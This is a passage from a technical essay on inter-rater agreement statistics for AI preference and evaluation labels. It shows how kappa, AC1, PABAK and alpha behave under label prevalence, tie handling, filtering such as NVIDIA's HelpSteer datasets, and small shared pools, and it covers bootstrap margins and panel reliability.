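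In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court judgments, two raters gave the form of a summary the same grade 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one grade. Yet weighted kappa was −0.11 with both linear and quadratic weights. This could happen if the raters used only two neighboring grades and never gave the rarer one to the same summary. The study relies on AC2 instead, which is reasonable for showing that the grades were close, but AC2 doesn't show that the raters could tell a better-formed summary from a worse one.

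### The same preferences, recorded two ways

Comparison labels are unusual because the analyst chooses the two categories. A doctor can't swap "sick" and "healthy" from one patient to the next, but the two answers in a pair have no natural order. If the developer shuffles which answer appears on the left and the analyst records choices as left or right, the labels stay close to 50–50 and the prevalence paradox mostly disappears. If the analyst instead records which system wrote the chosen answer, the paradox reappears whenever one system usually wins.

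Suppose raters compare systems X and Y, and every rater independently picks X's answer with probability 0.9 on every prompt. Two raters both pick X on 81% of answer pairs and both pick Y on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If X's answer is on the left in half of the pairs, with the same layout for both raters, they both pick the left answer on 41% of pairs and the right answer on another 41%.

| | Recorded by system | Recorded by position |
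|---|---|---|
| Both choose the same option | 81% X, 1% Y | 41% left, 41% right |
| Raters differ | 18% | 18% |
| Raw agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Expected agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.64 |
| PABAK | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| AC1 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Both kappas are correct. When choices are recorded by system, kappa measures whether raters agree on which prompts are exceptions to X's general superiority. Here they don't, because when one rater picks Y, another rater still has only a 10% chance of picking Y on the same prompt. Kappa for choices recorded by position measures whether raters agree on which answer is better when the analyst doesn't know which system wrote it. One rater's choice then matches another's 82% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess.

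The agreement formula for near-ties makes the difference exact. Let p be the preference probability for X's answer on one prompt, and let w be the average of p over all prompts, which is X's win rate. Then

kappa by system = (variance of p) / (w(1 − w))

kappa by position = 4 × the mean of (p − ½)²

In the example, p is 0.9 on every prompt, so its variance is zero, but it is always 0.4 from an even split. The formula for kappa by system also illustrates Kraemer's argument. If raters prefer X equally strongly on every prompt, they have no differences between prompts to agree on.

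The right kappa depends on how the developer will use the labels. Agreement by position is more relevant for training a reward model, because the model's input includes the answers but not the names of the systems. But a high value may come entirely from raters' preference for X's general style, in which case the labels may do little to help the reward model distinguish X's better answers from its worse ones. Agreement by system is more useful for finding the prompts on which X fails. To decide whether X is better overall, the developer needs the win rate and its margin of error, since neither kappa helps much with that.

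InstructGPT's outputs were preferred to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Two raters who each chose InstructGPT at that rate, independently of each other, would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of pairs. If OpenAI's unscreened raters had reached their 77.3% agreement only on comparisons like these, kappa would have been 0.55 by position but only 0.11 by system. They actually compared outputs from a wider mix of models, so the true kappa by system could be quite different.

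Shuffling the answers also weakens the case for AC1. Gwet's formula treats an even split between labels as evidence that raters are guessing, and at exactly 50–50 it counts every label as a possible coin flip. With shuffled answers, the even split comes from the layout and doesn't show how sure the raters were. AC1 then equals kappa and depends on the same assumption Gwet objected to, that all labels are random. PABAK, however, becomes easier to justify. For comparison labels, it is the kappa an analyst would get by recording the same choices by shuffled position, whereas for a medical test it describes an imaginary set of patients with the two diagnoses in equal numbers.

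If each rater sees a separately shuffled layout, "left" may refer to different answers for different raters, so the analyst should randomly label the answers in each pair A and B and record every choice under those labels. The bias paradox seldom has much effect when labels are shuffled. For example, if two raters agree on 73% of pairs, but one chooses the left-hand answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, their opposite habits raise kappa only from 0.46 to 0.48.

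### What a tie button changes

Shuffling can't balance ties, because a tie stays a tie whichever answer is on the left. If raters call a tie on a share t of the pairs and otherwise choose left and right equally often, then

expected agreement = (1 − t)² / 2 + t²

If raters call 20% of pairs ties and split the rest evenly between the two responses, expected agreement is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36, compared with 0.50 without ties. Raters who match on 72% of pairs would then have a kappa of 0.56 instead of 0.44. But a tie option usually lowers raw agreement too, so kappa may rise or fall.

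Expected agreement is lowest, at one third, when ties make up a third of the labels, and it rises as ties become more common. If two models are so similar that raters call a tie on 80% of pairs, expected agreement is 66%, and the prevalence paradox returns with "tie" as the dominant category. AC1 calculates expected agreement differently here as well. With three options, it is half the sum of q(1 − q) over the options, which gives 0.32 for the 40–40–20 split.

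### When the rare answer matters

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains a clear example of the prevalence paradox. It tests whether chatbots apply a remembered user preference, such as a taste for one kind of coffee, at the right times. As a quality check, two people judged whether the user's request was natural and answerable in each of 400 situations. Kappa is calculated the same way for these yes-or-no labels as for comparison labels. One person accepted 397 requests and the other 394, and they agreed on 97.75% of them. The agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010.

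The two people rejected three and six requests, with no overlap. With the same totals but one rejection in common, kappa would have been about 0.21. With two in common it would have been 0.44, and with all three, 0.66. When one answer is this rare, kappa depends on a handful of items, and a single changed label can move it across a whole Landis-Koch band.

Cicchetti and Feinstein's own solution to the paradoxes was to report agreement on each answer separately:

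agreement on yes = 2 × (both yes) / (all yes labels from both raters)

The same formula works for "no". In PairPref, agreement on "yes" is 98.9% and agreement on "no" is 0%. So the check is good evidence that nearly all the requests were acceptable, but it doesn't show that the two people could identify the bad ones. The AC1 of 0.98 reflects only the agreement on "yes".

The same two people also judged whether the user's preference applied in each situation. They agreed on 99.25% of these judgments, and kappa was 0.985. Raw agreement was only 1.5 points higher than before, but both answers were common because PairPref matches situations where a preference applies with situations where it doesn't. Pérez, Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Literature Reviews in Software Engineering*, relay advice from Lantz and Nebenzahl to design studies with this kind of balance from the start. But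 an analyst who adds extra rare cases to a sample from an existing dataset no longer measures agreement on that dataset.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) had people judge search results, and only 11.8% of the answers to one yes-or-no question were "yes". Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, both of which imply raw agreement of about 88%. When one person said yes, another said yes about 48% of the time, well above the 11.8% expected by chance. When one said no, another said no about 93% of the time. The high AC1 mostly reflects agreement on the common "no". The 48% matters more to anyone who planned to use the "yes" labels to find complete answers.

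### Which figures to report together

For two raters and two options, the table of four counts is the most useful thing to publish. It takes little more space than a coefficient, and readers can calculate raw agreement, kappa, PABAK and AC1 from it. With more raters or options, publishing the individual labels lets readers do the same.

When there is only room for a summary, raw agreement should be reported with kappa or alpha, its margin of error, and the share of labels in each category. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models gave the same safety verdict when a chatbot's answer appeared in six languages. On one set of questions, three models had nearly identical raw agreement, at 98.07%, 98.67% and 98.75%, but their alphas were 0.51, 0.09 and 0.29. A fourth gave the same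 verdict every time, so its alpha was undefined. Raw agreement alone would make all four models look equally dependable, but a reader who saw only alpha would miss how rarely their verdicts changed.

When one answer is rare, agreement on that answer is easier to interpret than AC1. A study that reports AC1 should also give kappa and avoid Landis and Koch's labels. If the data are comparisons, the study should also state the share of ties, how the calculation handled them, and whether the analyst recorded choices by position or by system. For the imaginary contest between X and Y, a good summary would be that X won 90% of comparisons and raters agreed on 82% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.64 by position and 0 by system.

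## How much does discarding labels raise the figure?

Developers often discard some labels before they calculate agreement, and they tend to discard the ones on which raters disagreed. This can raise the figure substantially. In one of NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, discarding labels raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878.

### Better guidelines and fewer ratings

For *HelpSteer2* (2024), Wang, Dong and colleagues had about 1,000 people in the United States rate single answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness and four other qualities. Three people rated each answer, and two more rated it if the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Answers received 3.41 ratings on average, so about a fifth had five ratings if the rest had three.

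Weighted kappa for helpfulness, with quadratic weights, was 0.465 at first. NVIDIA and its vendor, Scale AI, then made several changes:

- They clarified the guidelines on difficult cases, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear.
- They kept only the three closest ratings of each answer.
- At least two people reviewed every rating, and Scale AI removed ratings from people it considered untrustworthy or who often disagreed with others.

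Kappa rose to 0.706. NVIDIA then dropped both answers to a prompt if either answer's remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. This removed about 10% of the data and raised kappa to 0.791.

NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of all ratings. Keeping three ratings per answer, out of an average of 3.41, removes only about 12%, and dropping a tenth of the answers brings the total to about 21%. They must therefore have excluded more than half of the discarded ratings for other reasons, such as failed reviews or the removal of raters.

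Clearer guidelines are a real improvement because they should also help new raters agree about new answers. Discarding ratings can raise kappa even if nobody judges better. Removing raters may have some of each effect, because it excludes careless people but also careful people with unusual tastes.

The published figures don't show how much each change contributed. The paper lists all three before it gives the figure of 0.706, while Wang, Dong and colleagues credit the whole rise from 0.465 to clearer guidelines in their slides for *HelpSteer2*. To settle this, NVIDIA would need to publish kappa for all the ratings it collected under the revised guidelines, including any later removed. Zhang and colleagues found a kappa of 0.389 on unfiltered HelpSteer2 data, but they calculated it for preferences inferred from the ratings, so it isn't directly comparable.

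### Coin flips that always agree

In the extreme case, discarding labels can raise agreement from chance level to 100%. Suppose five people choose between two answers by flipping coins. Any two of them agree half the time, and kappa is 0. But at least three of the five votes must match, so if the developer keeps the three most similar votes for each pair of answers, raw agreement is 100% and kappa is 1. With four votes per pair, keeping the three most similar gives 75% agreement. With three votes, none are discarded and agreement stays at 50%.

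NVIDIA's procedure was much milder. Most answers in HelpSteer2 probably had only three ratings, and on a graded scale the three closest ratings can still differ. The raters were also clearly not guessing, since kappa started at 0.465.

NVIDIA added raters where the first three disagreed most, which is where keeping the closest three has the largest effect. Any five ratings between 0 and 4 include three that lie within two points of each other. (The gaps from the lowest rating to the middle one and from the middle one to the highest total at most four, so one of them is at most two.) An answer with five usable ratings could therefore never fail NVIDIA's final test, however much the raters disagreed. The answers that did fail presumably had fewer usable ratings, perhaps because reviewers had removed some.

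### A rise from selection alone

The HelpSteer2 raters also compared the two answers to each prompt directly. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published these comparisons as a separate dataset in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five raters graded each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They could mark both answers as invalid, but the scale had no zero, so they couldn't rate them as equal.

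| Step | Pairs left | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| All preferences | About 10,100 | 0.489 |
| Keep the three closest labels, then drop pairs where these span more than two points | 9,125 | 0.843 |
| Drop pairs whose average rounds to zero | 7,118 | 0.878 |

The first count is an estimate based on the 10% of pairs that the next step removed. All three kappas come from the same round of labeling under the same guidelines, so the entire increase is due to selection. Wang and colleagues write that "weeding out outlier annotations is an effective way to improve agreement", which is true of almost any set of labels.

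The two filters together also remove every disagreement about which answer is better. Labels that favor different answers can be within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1. If three labels include both, as in −1, −1 and 1, their average is a third of a point from zero, so it rounds to zero and the last step drops the pair. The remaining labels within each of the final 7,118 pairs therefore all favor the same answer, which makes raw agreement 100% by construction. Kappa is below 1 only because raters differ on how much better that answer is. Before the last step, 22% of the pairs still had a split vote, which puts raw agreement at about 85%.

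Random labels would also score high after this filtering. If three people each picked one of the six grades at random for every pair, the filters would discard three quarters of the pairs. Weighted kappa on the rest would be about 0.86, or 0.77 if the step from −1 to 1 counts as one point instead of two. The final 0.878 is therefore weak evidence that the raters were reliable. The unfiltered 0.489 is better evidence, because people choosing at random would score about 0.

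### HelpSteer3's 0.890

Wang, Zeng and colleagues recruited more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions for a larger dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). Raters for scientific and programming questions needed a relevant degree or work experience. Weighted kappa was 0.890 on 40,476 pairs.

This figure also comes after filtering. NVIDIA again kept the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the pair if they spanned more than two points. It also dropped any pair that even one rater had marked invalid, whereas for HelpSteer2-Preference it had excluded only that rater's label. Pairs whose average rounds to zero stayed in the published data and the agreement figure, but NVIDIA left them out when training reward models.

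The figure to compare with 0.890 is therefore 0.843, which also includes the zero-average pairs. The HelpSteer3 paper instead lists 0.878 for the earlier dataset, next to a count of 9,125 pairs, although that kappa was calculated on the 7,118 pairs left after the last filter. The increase from 0.843 to 0.890 is 0.047, about four times the 0.012 difference in the paper's comparison.

Specialist raters may explain some of this increase, but raters also used the ends of the scale more. The standard deviation of the average preferences was 1.95, up from 1.72. A wider spread increases the disagreement expected by chance, so the same differences between raters give a higher weighted kappa. By a rough calculation, the wider spread alone would raise kappa from 0.843 to about 0.88. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, intentionally or not, to give stronger judgments.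 They attribute the high kappa to recruitment, quality control and filtering together, and don't give an unfiltered figure alongside it.

The same filters explain the perfect scores in Khorasani and colleagues' HelpSteer3 audit. When the other raters' average strength was above 1.5, a dissenting label would have been more than two points from at least one of theirs, so NVIDIA would already have dropped the pair.

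### Forbidding, counting or removing ties

Studies can also discard disagreement through the way they treat ties. For example, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement with and without ties. In the MT-Bench study, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models to 80 questions and 80 follow-up questions. Raters could call a tie but were asked to do so sparingly. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the same answers.

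| Whose choices | Question | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two raters | First | 63% | 81% |
| Two raters | Follow-up | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and a rater | First | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 and a rater | Follow-up | 66% | 85% |

The paper's best-known finding is that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. This finding relies on the last column, which excludes ties. With ties included, the two rates are still similar, but both are closer to two thirds.

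Removing ties excluded about a third of the comparisons between raters on the first questions. The published counts imply that two raters chose the same winner 54% of the time and both called a tie 9% of the time. In 24% of cases, one chose a winner and the other called a tie, and in 13% they chose opposite winners. Depending on how ties are counted, the same votes can give four quite different agreement rates.

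| Treatment of ties | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie is a third answer | 63% | 35% | 0.43 |
| Raters must choose, and those who would call a tie flip a coin | 71% | 50% | 0.41 |
| Comparisons with a tie are removed | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
| A tie agrees with any answer | 87% | 69% | 0.59 |

Zheng and colleagues published only the 63% and 81% figures. The other values are estimates from their counts, and the chance rates assume that raters who didn't call a tie chose each side equally often. Chance-corrected agreement is almost the same whether ties are allowed or forbidden. It is much higher when ties are discarded, because that leaves out the comparisons that raters found closest.

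The coin-flip assumption may be too pessimistic, since people who are forced to choose may look harder for a difference. This was NVIDIA's reason for forbidding ties in HelpSteer2-Preference. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed what Wang and colleagues call a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. But Wang and colleagues counted these cases after keeping only the three closest labels, and three coin flips all match a quarter of the time even without that selection. The preferences they found are probably a mix of real ones and ones produced by the selection.

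Counting a tie as agreement with any answer is the most lenient approach. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) reports strict and lenient agreement rates for two AI judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. In one comparison, using the lenient rule raised agreement from 30.5% to 86.5%. Over the whole study, the judges called ties 32% and 17% of the time. Two judges who called ties that often and otherwise chose at random would agree about 72% of the time under the lenient rule, so 86.5% is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

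Removing ties can also hide differences between judges. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare anonymous chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people's votes 87% of the time and Anthropic's Claude did so 84% of the time when ties were removed. With ties included, the rates were 64% and 53%. Zheng and colleagues showed each judge the answers in both orders and counted a verdict as a tie if it changed with the order. Removing ties therefore removed these inconsistent verdicts too, leaving 63% of the comparisons for GPT-4 but only 48% for Claude.

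The number of ties depends heavily on the judge and the procedure. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged each pair of answers in one random order and called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions. A study that removes ties should therefore report what share of comparisons is left.

### Removing weak preferences

Bai and colleagues left the weakest preferences out of Anthropic's dataset based on how confident a single rater was, rather than whether several raters agreed. Unlike NVIDIA's filters, this doesn't guarantee agreement, because a second rater could still choose the other answer on any remaining pair.

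### Filtering for training

Filtering training data makes sense because a reward model usually learns from a winner and a loser, and when raters are evenly split, the choice of winner is close to arbitrary. NVIDIA excluded zero-average pairs from training because they "may introduce noise". NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, which prepares the data for another training method, uses the same answer as both winner and loser in such a pair, with a warning that "we don't know which response is better". Because the two answers are identical, the pair has no effect on which answers the model learns to prefer.

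If 60% of the rater pool prefers one answer in a pair, the majority of three raters will favor that answer 65% of the time. If the developer keeps only pairs on which all three raters agree, 77% of the remaining labels will favor that answer, but the developer will discard 72% of such pairs.

This benefit disappears if the developer collects five votes and keeps the three most similar. Agreement among those three is always 100%, but they only repeat the majority vote of all five, which favors the more popular answer 68% of the time. They are less likely to be right than three votes that were unanimous without selection.

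Developers can also keep disputed pairs and train on the size of the split. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each answer. Two votes for A, one for B and one tie give A 2.5 of the four votes, or 62.5%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a score gap of about 0.5, so the reward model can learn that A is only slightly preferred. The method drops only exact splits. Training on the size of the split seems better than strict filtering when disagreement reflects differences in taste, which Zhang and colleagues found to be common. Wang and colleagues also attribute some disagreement in HelpSteer2 to individual preferences rather than misunderstandings.

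Filtering may be justified for training, but kappa on the filtered labels is poor evidence of how reliable the raters were. To show reliability, a developer should report agreement on all the labels, along with the share of labels and pairs that each filter removed. To find out whether people agree on the remaining pairs, the developer can give a random sample to new raters and keep all the new labels. De Langis and colleagues did roughly this when they relabeled Anthropic's data, and they found low agreement even though Anthropic had already removed the weakest preferences.

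## How is agreement estimated when few pairs are labeled twice?

Most preference datasets have one label for nearly every pair and several labels only for a small shared pool, as in OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 projects. Any agreement figure has to come from that pool.

A few raters also tend to do much of the work. For example, about 20 raters produced about 80% of the data that Bai and colleagues collected. Even if those 20 contributed equally, two randomly chosen labels would come from the same person at least 3.2% of the time. By that measure, the dataset is at most as varied as one labeled by 31 equally busy raters, regardless of how many people took part.

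### Two named raters or a changing crowd

Cohen's kappa requires two specific people to label the same pairs, because it calculates expected agreement from how often each person chooses each option. A project with 1,000 raters has 499,500 possible combinations of two people, and most of them may never label the same pair. If two raters label ten of the same pairs and would agree 72% of the time in the long run, the 95% margin of error on their agreement is about 28 percentage points. A kappa from so few pairs is almost worthless, and it is undefined if both raters chose A every time.

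Some analysts pool the labels instead. They put one label for each pair in a first column and the other in a second, then calculate kappa as if each column were a person. If the order of the labels is random, both columns contain A about equally often, and the result is practically Scott's pi. If the order isn't random, it can change kappa. In the first example, two raters matched on 73 of 100 pairs. If a spreadsheet sorts the two labels for each pair alphabetically, every disagreement becomes an A followed by a B. The columns then look as if one rater favored A and the other favored B, and kappa rises from 0.46 to 0.50.

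That error is small but easy to avoid by calculating pi or alpha. Wang and colleagues chose Cohen's kappa for HelpSteer2 because their 1,000 raters rarely shared items, but that is a reason to prefer alpha.

Fleiss' kappa works with changing raters, but the standard version needs the same number of labels on every pair. If x_A of a pair's J raters choose A and x_B choose B, the pair's agreement is

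(x_A² + x_B² − J) / (J(J − 1))

and J is the same throughout the calculation. An analyst whose pairs have two, three or five labels must either discard some labels or change the formula. The generalization by Moons and Vandervieren allows the number to vary and gives the same result as Fleiss' kappa when it doesn't.

Checco, Roitero and colleagues (2017), in *Let's Agree to Disagree*, argue that none of the usual measures suits crowdsourcing, because researchers developed them for a few experts who double-judge a small set of items. They propose Φ, a measure for graded scales that lets each item have its own average grade and estimates how tightly the grades cluster around those averages. Φ is 1 when raters give identical grades, 0 when their grades are spread evenly over the scale, and −1 when they split between the two ends.

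Φ is of little use for plain A-or-B labels, which have no grades between the two extremes. It also has a problem similar to AC1's. If everyone marks every pair "A slightly better" without reading, Φ will be high even though the labels don't depend on the answers.

### Calculating alpha with missing labels

Krippendorff's alpha needs neither named raters nor equal numbers of labels. Suppose a dataset has four pairs:

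| Pair | Labels | Matching rater-rater comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, A, A | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | A, B | 0 of 1 |
| 3 | B, B | 1 of 1 |
| 4 | B | – |

A rater-rater comparison here is between two people's labels for the same pair. Pair 4 has only one label, so it drops out. That leaves seven labels, four A and three B.

To calculate observed disagreement for alpha, each label is given the share of the other labels on its pair that differ from it, and these shares are averaged over all seven labels. The share is 0 for the five labels on pairs 1 and 3, and 1 for the two labels on pair 2, so observed disagreement is 2/7. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn from the seven without replacement differ, which is (2 × 4 × 3) / (7 × 6) = 4/7. Alpha is therefore 1 − (2/7) / (4/7) = 0.50.

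Alpha can be calculated for a dataset with missing labels, but it excludes pairs with a single label. If 500 of 100,000 pairs have a second label, alpha measures agreement only on those 500.

In a very small pool, alpha also depends on which answer the analyst arbitrarily called A. Swapping the letters on pair 3 makes both of its labels A. Nobody's preference has changed, but the pool now has six As and one B, so expected disagreement falls to 2/7 and alpha drops from 0.50 to 0.

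Checco and colleagues give a similar example with five people and two yes-or-no items. Reversing the question for one item moves alpha from −0.125 to 0.28, while raw agreement stays at 60%. They report raw agreement as 33%, but six of the ten pairs of raters agree on each item. With 100 double-labeled pairs and random lettering, this effect seldom changes alpha by more than 0.02. For much smaller pools, 2A − 1 is safer because it doesn't depend on the lettering.

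### Counting pairs, labels or comparisons

Raw agreement on the four pairs can be 67%, 71% or 80%. The last column below shows the chance-corrected value for each, with expected disagreement kept at 4/7.

| What counts equally | Calculation | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair | (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 | 67% | 0.42 |
| Each label | (3 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 1) / 7 | 71% | 0.50 |
| Each rater-rater comparison | (3 + 0 + 1) / (3 + 1 + 1) | 80% | 0.65 |

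Counting pairs equally makes sense for estimating how often two people would agree on a typical pair. But a pair with two labels, whose agreement can only be 0% or 100%, then counts as much as a pair with 20 labels. Counting labels equally gives more weight to pairs with more labels, and only this version is Krippendorff's alpha.

Counting rater-rater comparisons equally gives heavily labeled pairs much more weight than counting labels equally, because a pair with k labels produces k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. *SpeechCritic* (2026), which trains an AI judge of speech on human preferences, collected three labels for most pairs of recordings but 20 labels for each of 30 "anchor" pairs. Those 30 anchors would have as much weight as 1,900 ordinary pairs if comparisons counted equally, but only as much as 200 if labels did.

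*MPJudge* (2025), a study of paintings inspired by music, gives a formula for alpha that weights all rater-rater comparisons equally. This doesn't affect the study's observed disagreement, which is the same under all three methods because five of its 30 experts scored every item. In a dataset where the number of labels varies by item, the formula would compute a different statistic from standard alpha.

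If the number of labels a pair receives is unrelated to how hard the pair is, all three methods estimate the same quantity, and their results differ only because of sampling noise. It is still useful to report which method a study used.

Agreement estimates can also weight each rater by the amount of work the rater did, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they estimated 73% agreement between hired raters and researchers. Suppose 20 busy raters supply 80% of the labels and agree with the researchers 75% of the time, while 80 occasional raters supply the rest and agree 60% of the time. Averaging over raters equally gives 63% agreement. Weighting them by the number of labels they supplied gives 72%, which describes the training data better.

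### How many pairs are enough?

For double-labeled pairs that are independent of each other, the 95% margin on raw agreement A is about

1.96 × √(A(1 − A) / number of pairs)

Kappa is about 2A − 1, so its margin is twice as large. At 72% agreement, the margins are as follows.

| Double-labeled pairs | Margin on raw agreement | Margin on kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 points | 0.18 |
| 400 | 4 points | 0.09 |
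| 1,000 | 3 points | 0.06 |
| 2,500 | 2 points | 0.04 |

If two datasets each have 100 double-labeled pairs, the margin of error on the difference between their agreement rates is about 12 points, so many of the differences between published figures could be noise.

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more pairs and more labels per pair. With 600 labels, labeling 300 pairs twice each gives a margin of error of about 5 points. Labeling 30 pairs twenty times each gives about 4 points if the raters split 83–17 on every pair. But if they are unanimous on 44% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, the margin is about 9 points, because the number of unanimous pairs among the 30 varies by chance.

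Labeling more pairs is the safer way to measure agreement. *SpeechCritic* instead used its 20 labels to check whether the majority choice of three people stays the same with a larger panel.

### Comparisons that are not independent

The margins above are too narrow if several pairs come from one ranking, because those pairs are not independent. In the InstructGPT project, a rater who ranked nine answers produced 36 pairs, but anyone who ranks answer 1 above answer 2 and answer 2 above answer 3 has also ranked answer 1 above answer 3. Nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders, while 36 independent choices could come out in about 69 billion ways.

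If two people rank nine answers at random, they agree on half of the 36 pairs on average. But pairs from the same ranking aren't independent, so the variance of that share is 2.6 times what 36 independent coin flips would give. The 36 pairs therefore estimate agreement only about as precisely as 14 independent pairs would. Real rankings may give even less precise estimates, since the answers to some prompts are all easier to compare than the answers to others.

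Dependence also arises when many people judge the same few tasks. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,530 comparison labels from lawyers on AI-written legal documents for *JudgmentBench*. The documents covered 30 tasks at three levels of quality. If each task had one document per level, there were only 90 pairs of documents, with an average of 17 labels each. That gives about 12,000 comparisons between raters. If these were independent, the agreement rate would have a margin of error of less than one percentage point. But they all come from the same 30 tasks, and another 30 could easily be harder or easier.

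An analyst can allow for this with a bootstrap. The analyst draws prompts at random, with repeats allowed, until the new sample has as many prompts as the original. Each time a prompt is drawn, all its pairs and labels are included. The analyst recalculates agreement, repeats the process a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Schmidt and colleagues used this method in a study of search results. They had 46 people grade documents and used the grades to infer which of two result lists each person preferred. Any two people preferred the same list 72.1% of the time. Kappa was 0.421, with an interval of 0.335 to 0.505, a margin of about 0.085. Three people judged each of 311 pairs of lists, giving at most 933 comparisons between raters. If those comparisons had been independent, the margin would have been about 0.06.

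Resampling prompts shows how the result might change with different prompts, but it keeps the same raters. When 20 raters produce most of the labels, one careless or unusual rater can change agreement on hundreds of pairs. The analyst should therefore resample raters as well, leaving out comparisons between two copies of the same rater, because they would always match. A simpler check is to remove one rater at a time. When Schmidt and colleagues did so, agreement on the preferred list stayed between 70.2% and 73.8%, so no single rater was responsible for the result.

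### When the shared pool differs from the rest

A larger pool reduces the margin of error, but it doesn't remove the bias if the pool is unlike the rest of the data. Suppose raters agree on 65% of hard pairs and 85% of easy ones, and 80% of the dataset is hard. Overall agreement is 69%. If half of the shared pool is easy, perhaps because the developer chose clear examples for training raters, measured agreement is 75%, and kappa is 0.50 instead of 0.38. A developer who knows which pairs are easy can correct the estimate by weighting the two groups by their shares of the full dataset. It is simpler to choose the shared pairs at random before anyone labels them.

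The pool can also become outdated. Ziegler and colleagues checked agreement on 100 queries whose answers all came from the original language model, before any training on human preferences. Their figures therefore don't show whether agreement changed once training had altered the model's answers.

Extra labels for disputed pairs cause a less obvious bias when the developer includes them in the agreement calculation. Suppose two people label every pair and agree on 72%, and the developer asks a third person to break the tie on the other 28%. The third label must match one of the first two, so every disputed pair now has one match among its three comparisons between raters.

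| What counts equally | Agreement with tie-breaking labels included |
|---|---|
| Each pair | 81% |
| Each label | 75% |
| Each rater-rater comparison | 64% |

All three figures are wrong, some too high and others too low. Counting pairs equally gives partial credit to pairs on which the first two people disagreed. Counting comparisons equally gives disputed pairs three times the weight of the others. The correct figure is still 72%, which the developer can get by using only the first two labels for every pair. HelpSteer2 added two more raters when the first three disagreed enough, so the same method would use only the first three ratings of each answer.

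### One label or a panel average

A panel's average rating is more reliable than one person's. Suppose each rating consists of a signal that raters share plus noise of the individual's own, and let r be the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the signal. Averaging k ratings leaves the signal unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by k, so

reliability of the average = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

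The Spearman-Brown formula, published in 1910, estimates the reliability of several raters' average from the reliability of a single rater. In a recent example, the search study by Schmidt and colleagues, alpha for one person's grade of a document, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 0.571. Each document had grades from at least three people, and the reliability of their average was 0.802. The formula gives 0.80 for three people.

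Both numbers are calculated from the same grades. The first measures how closely one person's grade matches another's, and the second estimates how closely the panel's average would match that of a new panel of the same size. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that 0.571 is below the level Krippendorff considers reliable, and they base their analyses on panel averages and majority verdicts.

| Reliability of one rating | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 13 |
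|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on WordSim-353, a benchmark in which 13 people rated the similarity of the words in each of 353 pairs. They repeated the study twice on Mechanical Turk. Alpha between the two repetitions was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13 ratings. The formula closely predicted the results for panels of every size up to 13 using only two ratings per item, whereas comparing two panels of 13 directly takes 26 ratings per item.

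The formula applies to averages, but developers often take a majority vote instead. Wong and Paritosh know of no coefficient that converts the reliability of single two-way labels into that of a majority vote. The two example datasets in the discussion of near-ties, both with 72% raw agreement, show why no such conversion can work in general. Single labels have a kappa of 0.44 in both datasets, so the formula gives 0.70 in both for the share of votes for A on a panel of three. But the kappa between the majority verdicts of two such panels is about 0.72 in the dataset where raters split 83–17 on every pair, and only 0.44 in the dataset that mixes unanimous pairs with coin flips.

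To measure the reliability of a majority vote directly, a developer can give the same pairs to two separate panels and calculate kappa between their verdicts.

Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both the single-rater and the panel figure, and leave open whether thresholds such as Landis and Koch's should apply to panels. Their caution is sensible because the panel figure will pass 0.80 on almost any task with some shared signal if enough people rate each item. For training data with one label per pair, the single-rater figure is the relevant one.

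### Would another group of raters agree?

A high coefficient can still be specific to the raters who took part. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) studied this with 4 million judgments of facial expressions in videos, from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. Although the videos and instructions were the same in all three cities, kappa for "contemplation" was 0.05 in Mexico City and 0.745 in Kuala Lumpur. Bootstrapping the data from one city would not have revealed this difference, because every new sample would contain only raters from that city.

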